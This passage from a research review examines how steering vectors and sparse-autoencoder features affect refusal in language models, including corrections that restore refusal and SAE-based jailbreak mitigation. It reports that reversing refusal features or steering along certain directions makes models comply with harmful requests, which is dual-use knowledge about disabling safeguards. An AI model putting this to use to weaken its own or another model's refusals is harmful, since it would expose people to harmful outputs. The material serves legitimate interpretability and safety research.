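If a known refusal direction captures only some of the damage, a researcher can try to learn the harmful part from its effects. Li and Kasneci did this for vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. For each vector v, they trained a direction b of length one, removed it from v and restored the original length:

w = v − (b · v) b

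v* = w |v| / |w|

Training optimized b to preserve refusals of harmful requests under steering, while requiring the corrected vector v* to keep the intended effect of v and not increase refusals of harmless requests. The table gives rates of compliance with harmful requests, averaged over the three vectors and seven test settings, one without an attack and six with different attacks.

| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
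|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Steered | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The correction also worked against three attacks not used in training. The intended effects averaged 105% of their original size in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. The correction is a much better practical repair than removing the refusal direction.

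Li and Kasneci argue that the damage comes from a separable component of each vector. The directions they learned have cosines with one another from 0.24 to 0.84, but they do not report cosines with the refusal direction. The learned directions must differ from the refusal direction to produce such different results. It is unclear whether they capture other refusal directions, harm recognition or something else.

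### Whether the correction removes harm or adds refusal

Removing a direction sounds like pure subtraction, but it can give a vector content that it lacked. Suppose the first axis represents a trait, the second represents refusal, and v = (1, 0) has no refusal content. Let b be (0.2, −0.98). Then b · v = 0.2, and removing b gives

w = (1, 0) − 0.2 × (0.2, −0.98) = (0.96, 0.196)

Restoring the length gives about (0.98, 0.20). The corrected vector keeps 98% of v's trait component and now pushes towards refusal, although v contained nothing harmful to remove.

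A suitable b can turn v into any vector of the same length less than 90 degrees from it. Training therefore searches half of all possible directions for one that keeps the trait and preserves refusal. Finding such a vector doesn't show that v consisted of a useful part and a harmful part.

For the same reason, the method can't measure how many dimensions the harmful part has. Removing several directions and restoring the length also gives a vector less than 90 degrees from v, and removing a single well-chosen direction could have produced the same vector. Li and Kasneci found that removing two, four or eight learned directions brought no clear overall benefit over removing one, and any differences must come from how effective the training was at finding directions.

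The training objective also rewards added refusal. It compares the probabilities of a small set R of words typical of refusals:

D = Σ p(s) log (p(s) / q(s)), summed over the words s in R

p is the unsteered model's prediction and q is the steered model's. If steering makes refusal words more likely, D becomes negative, and training keeps lowering it. In Qwen 14B, the average loss ended below zero.

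The result is clearest in Qwen 7B. Steering raised its harmful compliance rate from 24.5% to 35.0%. The correction then lowered the rate by 19.3 points, so nearly half of the reduction went beyond undoing the damage from steering. With a vector for short answers, which has less to do with refusal than the other three, the correction moved the rate from 8.0 points above the unsteered rate to 12.3 points below it.

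An experiment on Llama's corrigibility vector confirms that the procedure can create refusal. Without either constraint, the corrected vector raised refusals of harmless requests by 50 percentage points over the unsteered model. Merely deleting a component that weakens refusal should not have this effect. With both constraints, refusals of harmless requests stayed slightly below the unsteered rate.

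Added refusal content explains only part of the effect. If a vector has a component along a refusal direction, that component should strengthen refusal when the vector is added and weaken it when the vector is subtracted. In Qwen 7B, however, the corrected vectors lowered harmful compliance by an average of 9 points when added and 15 when subtracted, while refusals of harmless requests rose by at most one point. Training both added and subtracted the vectors, so it may have found ones that disrupt the attacks themselves, which also depend on the model following unusual instructions.

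The Llama results are the best evidence that the correction actually removed the interference. The original vectors weakened refusal under AutoDAN and some other attacks whether the researchers added or subtracted them. With the corrected vectors, compliance was close to the unsteered rate in both cases, and under AutoDAN it rose by no more than 2 points at the strongest settings. We would expect this if each original vector had a component along one of the sensitive directions that Azizi and colleagues found in the same model, since a push either way along such a direction could disrupt refusal.

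To test directly whether the harm can be separated from the trait, researchers could steer with only the part that the correction removes, (b · v) b. If the two are separable, this part should weaken refusal without producing the trait. Researchers could also stop rewarding refusal beyond the unsteered level, which would show whether the method can restore the model's original safety without increasing it.

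The nearest existing test uses a vector that played no part in training the directions. Li and Kasneci averaged the learned directions for the three traits in Qwen 7B and removed this average from a sycophancy vector. Steering with the vector then raised harmful compliance by 4.7 points instead of 10.6, and still had its intended effect. Because they fixed the direction in advance, the result can't come from a search tailored to that vector. It suggests that different trait vectors share some harmful content, although removing a direction trained on the sycophancy vector itself lowered harmful compliance much further, to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

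## What sparse autoencoders show about refusal features

Li and Kasneci had to search for the harmful part of each steering vector, and the search could add refusal as well as remove that part. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem because it is trained to reconstruct activations, not to preserve refusals. If superposition causes the interference, an SAE that undoes the superposition should represent refusal with one or more dedicated features. Changing those features should not affect the model's other abilities.

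### What a perfect dictionary could do

That prediction is too strong, even for an SAE that recovers every feature exactly. A difference-in-means vector for refusal is probably a mixture,

v = d_f + Σ ε_j d_j

where d_f is the direction of the refusal feature and the ε_j are stray amounts of other features. Steering with d_f alone avoids the stray amounts. But in superposition, it still shifts the model's reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with d_f. An SAE can give researchers a purer vector, but it can't make the model's own directions perpendicular.

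The superposition view predicts that steering with a refusal feature should cause fewer side effects than steering with a difference-in-means vector that changes refusal by the same amount. Small pushes along the feature's direction, d_f, should have almost no side effects because the network's nonlinear steps filter out small interference. Larger pushes should mostly disturb features whose directions overlap with d_f.

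### Amplifying a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on layer 6 and recorded which features were active while the model refused one harmful request. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They amplified these features on a sample of 250 prompts and chose feature 22373, which raised refusals most consistently.

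They steered by clamping, which fixes the feature's activation z_f at a constant c. Since they also kept the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, clamping amounts to

h′ = h + (c − z_f) d_f

The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt containing an instruction to consider safety. The refusal rates come from WildGuard, a public test set that includes disguised requests. The attacks are multi-turn conversations that lead up to a harmful request.

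| | Unsteered | c = 10 | c = 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

Steering made the model much safer on both tests but greatly lowered its benchmark scores. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. Scores fell in every broad subject area of MMLU, including mathematics, and the steered model chose answer C far more often than the other options. Part of the drop may therefore come from how the model picks answers rather than from missing knowledge. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering also raised refusals of harmful WildGuard requests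 from 59.8% to 80.0% and lowered the MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

The results also showed little sign that any clamp value could steer the model effectively without harming its other abilities. The model's text usually began to change only at clamp values above 10, but its GSM8K score had already fallen by 12.5 points at 10.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether refusal caused the drop in benchmark scores by amplifying a feature that makes the model discuss Western philosophy. This also lowered scores, in some cases by more than amplifying the refusal feature did. They conclude that the drop comes from feature steering in general rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. The result makes it unlikely that refusal is unusually entangled with arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the damage comes from superposition or general disturbance, since both predict that a strong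 push along any feature does damage. Telling them apart would require steering with random vectors of the same length, which the experiment didn't include.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features in Qwen3-1.7B connected with how the model talks about itself and about philosophy. As a control, they used random pushes that changed the activations' length and angle by the same amount. On ordinary tasks such as writing a recipe, suppressing the features produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random pushes. The random pushes still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. A push's size therefore does some damage by itself, but suppressing the model's own features does more damage, and of a different kind. The same contrast appeared in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

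### Harm features and refusal features

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to look for the features behind refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each layer they took the ten features closest to the refusal direction, estimated how much each contributed to the first word of a refusal, and kept the 20 most important overall. Reversing these features made both models comply with harmful requests. In Gemma, choosing features by cosine similarity alone failed to find the important ones.

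Yeo and colleagues repeated the search for seven categories of harm. Some features appeared in every category (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama), and others appeared in only some. The shared features had more influence on refusal, so the researchers call them refusal features and the rest harm features. Reversing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Reversing random sets with 100 times as many features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

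Recognizing harm thus seems to contribute to refusal, as the work on separate harmfulness and refusal directions suggested. But about half of the refusal features' activity remained, so it must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from harm features that the search missed. The 19% for random features in Llama shows that a large untargeted change can weaken the refusal signal itself.

The side effects were much smaller than in Phi-3 Mini. Reversing the 20 features changed GSM8K scores by −2.1 points in Gemma and +0.5 in Llama, and scores on ARC, a set of science questions, by −0.8 and −4.1. This looks like clean control of refusal, but the two interventions are hard to compare. Yeo and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by a constant k, which gives

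h′ = h + (k − 1) z_f d_f

On an arithmetic question, a refusal feature's activation z_f is near zero, so the intervention does almost nothing. Clamping the feature to c adds nearly the full c d_f to the model's activations on the same question. The small losses therefore show that refusal features are barely active on harmless questions, not that pushing activations along them would do little damage.

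The search also couldn't have found features like the harmless SAE features that broke the most refusals in *The Rogue Scalpel*, because those had cosines near zero with the refusal direction. It considered only features near that direction, with average cosines of 0.23 for refusal features and 0.19 for harm features. A method that starts from the model's computation would be less restricted. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) used the gradient of the refusal direction with respect to earlier activations, and found interpretable features that contribute to refusal and fit the content of the prompt.

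*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) decomposes the refusal direction differently, into features for style, including hedging, official-sounding deference, politeness and apology. Only one of these features produced the opening token that carried the direction's causal effect. This fits the view that training on stock openings shapes refusal. However, the study compared refusals with wrong answers, so refusals of harmful requests may break down differently.

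### The components that carry refusal steering

Instead of splitting the activations into features, Cheng and colleagues traced how a refusal vector acts on the rest of the network. They treated the model as a graph whose edges connect one component's output to another's input, and ranked the edges by their contribution to the steered answer. For a subset C of the edges, they measured

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(all) − m(∅))

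where m is the model's preference for the steered next token over the unsteered one. C keeps its steered values while every other edge returns to its unsteered value. In Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, between 8% and 11% of the edges were enough for a faithfulness of 85%. The remaining edges had almost no effect by themselves.

Attention uses scores to determine which earlier tokens a component reads and values to determine what it takes from them. Holding all the scores at their unsteered levels reduced the effect of steering by only 9% on average, while holding the values fixed reduced it by 64%. Blocking the vector's direct effect on the feed-forward components reduced the steering effect by 45%. These shares overlap because each part affects the others, but they show that steering mostly changes what information the model passes along rather than which tokens it reads.

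One attention component in Gemma counteracted the steering by removing concepts related to harm. Cheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that superposition may be the reason, because representing a concept well in some components may force others to represent its opposite.

A small set of edges would make refusal easier to isolate only if other behaviours didn't use the same edges, and the study looked only at refusal. Tracing a harmless vector that also breaks refusals would be useful. If the vector's effect on refusal passed through the edges that carry refusal steering, general disturbance would be a less likely explanation.

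### Predicting side effects before steering

If overlap between features causes side effects, the geometry of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary should predict which features cause them when steered. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested this on 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan added each feature's direction at the last token of many Wikipedia passages and measured two properties.

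The first, stability, is how consistently the feature changes the model's output. With Δ_i for the change in the scores of all possible next tokens on passage i, and Δ̄ for the average change,

stability = average of |cos(Δ_i, Δ̄)|

The second measure, collateral spread, is the number of features in a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of Δ_i. Without this division, a feature could appear to have few side effects only because its effect is small.

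Duan then tried to predict both from statistics available before steering. These included crowding (how close a feature's direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary), how often features are active together, and the direct footprint (the effect the direction would have on token scores if it went straight to the output). In all four models, these statistics together predicted side effects better than a feature's frequency or typical strength did, though they predicted them least well in Gemma.

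The best predictor varied across models. In GPT-2-small, crowding, the predictor that superposition most clearly implies, had the strongest correlation with the number of disturbed features (0.47). In Pythia and Llama, the direct footprint was the best predictor, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. In Gemma, it was the length of the vector that the encoder uses to detect the feature, which correlated with stability at 0.35. Superposition may well contribute, but these results don't show that overlap is the main cause.

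The predictions had some practical value. On new passages, the Llama features that Duan expected to be clean had 26% less collateral spread than those expected to be messy, but they weren't significantly more stable. In GPT-2-small, the features expected to be clean had less collateral spread and were more stable. In Pythia they were more stable but had no less collateral spread, and in Gemma they had 4% less collateral spread but were no more stable.

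The stability figures may help explain why a vector that breaks one refusal often fails on another. In Llama, stability was only about 0.22. If each Δ_i is a shared effect plus a part specific to the passage, a cosine of 0.22 means the shared effect accounts for roughly 5% of the squared length (0.22²). Even a single feature, added at a fixed strength, mostly does different things in different contexts. Duan didn't measure refusal, though, and the pushes were probably much smaller than those in *The Rogue Scalpel*.

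### Why the choice of dictionary matters

How well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes a model depends on the data used to train it. In *SAEs Are Highly Dataset Dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE on the activations of a small Qwen chat model as it processed web text. The SAE couldn't reconstruct the refusal direction from a few interpretable features, and its most refusal-related feature was less effective for steering than the direction itself. Either the SAE lacked the relevant concepts or it had spread them across many features. An SAE trained on chat data did better.

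Yeo and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in Gemma. SAEs trained on the base model reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, so about 26% of the reconstruction's squared length pointed elsewhere. Training the SAEs further on chats raised the similarity to 0.98 and cut that share to about 4%. A refusal feature from a poorly matched SAE could therefore cause side effects because the SAE mixed other directions into it, even if the model itself kept refusal separate.

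Dictionary size also affects how refusal is divided into features. A small dictionary may merge refusal with apology or politeness, so that steering one changes the others. Refusal may be split by topic in a large dictionary, so a single feature controls only part of the behaviour. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite work that found no basic set of features that holds across dictionary sizes. When Duan replaced Llama's 32,000-feature dictionaries with ones four times as large, side effects remained predictable, but screening now improved stability instead of collateral spread.

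The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed used to start its training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one component of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The SAEs shared just 30% of their features. If one SAE had a clean refusal feature and another didn't, it would be hard to say which described the model.

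### What a feature's label leaves out

A feature's label comes from the texts that activate it, which may have little to do with the feature's effect when added. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features in two Gemma 2 models as input features, which are active on the words their direction represents, and as output features, which make the model write those words when amplified. Few features scored highly on both. Input features were common in the first half of the network and output features in the last third, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Labels may therefore be least informative around the middle layers, where steering most often breaks refusals.

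Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature in Qwen that, judging by the texts that activated it most, represented disclaimers in which a model says it is only an AI. Without steering, Qwen gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced this to zero, the opposite of the effect those texts suggested. At moderate strength, the model sometimes adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead.

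The same gap may explain why features with harmless labels, such as "brand identity", disrupted refusal in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Joad and colleagues also begin by ranking features by how much more often they are active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. But they then intervene on the features to see whether refusal changes.

### Choosing features by their effects

Several recent papers argue that earlier studies steered with the wrong features. Arad and colleagues kept only features with a high output score and tested them on AxBench, which rates steered answers from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the instruction and use of the intended concept. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in a later layer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features with the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and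 came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Both methods still did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

These results show that choosing features well makes steering more effective and the steered text more fluent. They don't show whether steering with the same features would weaken refusal, because AxBench doesn't test harmful requests. A feature that makes a model write fluently about baseball could still make it less likely to refuse such requests.

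Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) reply more directly to O'Brien and colleagues in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. They compared the features active on the words of a harmful request when it stood alone and when it appeared inside an attack prompt. They then steered the features that changed most consistently back towards their values without the attack. Across four chat models and 13 kinds of attack, this gave a better balance of safety and ability than steering with an ordinary difference in means. MMLU scores stayed almost unchanged even when safety improved a great deal. They usually had to steer tens or hundreds of features, and they suggest that earlier attempts did badly partly because those used only a handful.

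As the method improved safety, the model got steadily worse at following instructions. The two effects may be linked, since many attacks rely on the model following unusual instructions.

The success is also weaker evidence about superposition than it seems. As Assogba and colleagues prove, changing a fixed set of features by fixed amounts is the same as adding one ordinary vector to the residual stream:

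h′ = h + α Σ_f Δ_f d_f

where the sum covers the chosen features and Δ_f is the average change in each. The SAE therefore helped to find a better vector, but the model received the same kind of push as in any other steering. When the researchers stopped matching words and chose features only by the size of their change, ability collapsed in Llama, so the dictionary alone wasn't enough. Applying their word-matching step without an SAE didn't work either. The SAE does seem to help separate useful changes from stray ones, which is the part of the superposition prediction that concerns purer vectors.

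### What a failure to isolate refusal would mean

Suppose researchers used a well-matched SAE, chose features by their effects, and still couldn't change refusal without changing other behaviour. The general-disturbance view predicts this result, because steering with even a perfectly chosen feature changes the activations by a large amount. If this view is right, random vectors of the same length should do similar damage, and the damage should disappear at small strengths. The placeholder text in Qwen already counts against the simplest version of this view.

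If superposition causes the side effects of steering the refusal feature, the features whose directions are closest to it should change most, even when their meanings are unrelated to refusal. Steering by the same amount should also do less damage in wider models, provided that their margins are no smaller. If the side effects did not correlate with overlap between directions, that would be strong evidence against the superposition view. A failed test with a mismatched dictionary, however, would be weak evidence about the model.

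Under the training view, refusal may instead have no feature of its own because training built it from existing features, such as those for harm, apology and the first word of a reply. Steering any of these would also affect other behaviour. If so, models with the same architecture but different safety training should differ in how easily an SAE can isolate refusal. Labunets's models with one to sixteen refusal openings would be good for testing this.

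The fourth explanation is about what the steering vectors contain, so it hardly matters whether refusal can be isolated. Researchers could test it more directly with an SAE by adding a JSON or trait vector to harmful requests and checking which features change in the same layer, before any later component has responded. If refusal or harm features weakened in that layer, the vector itself would contain something that opposes them, though the overlap could still come from superposition. If they weakened only several layers later, the model's own processing must have turned a seemingly unrelated change into a weaker refusal.
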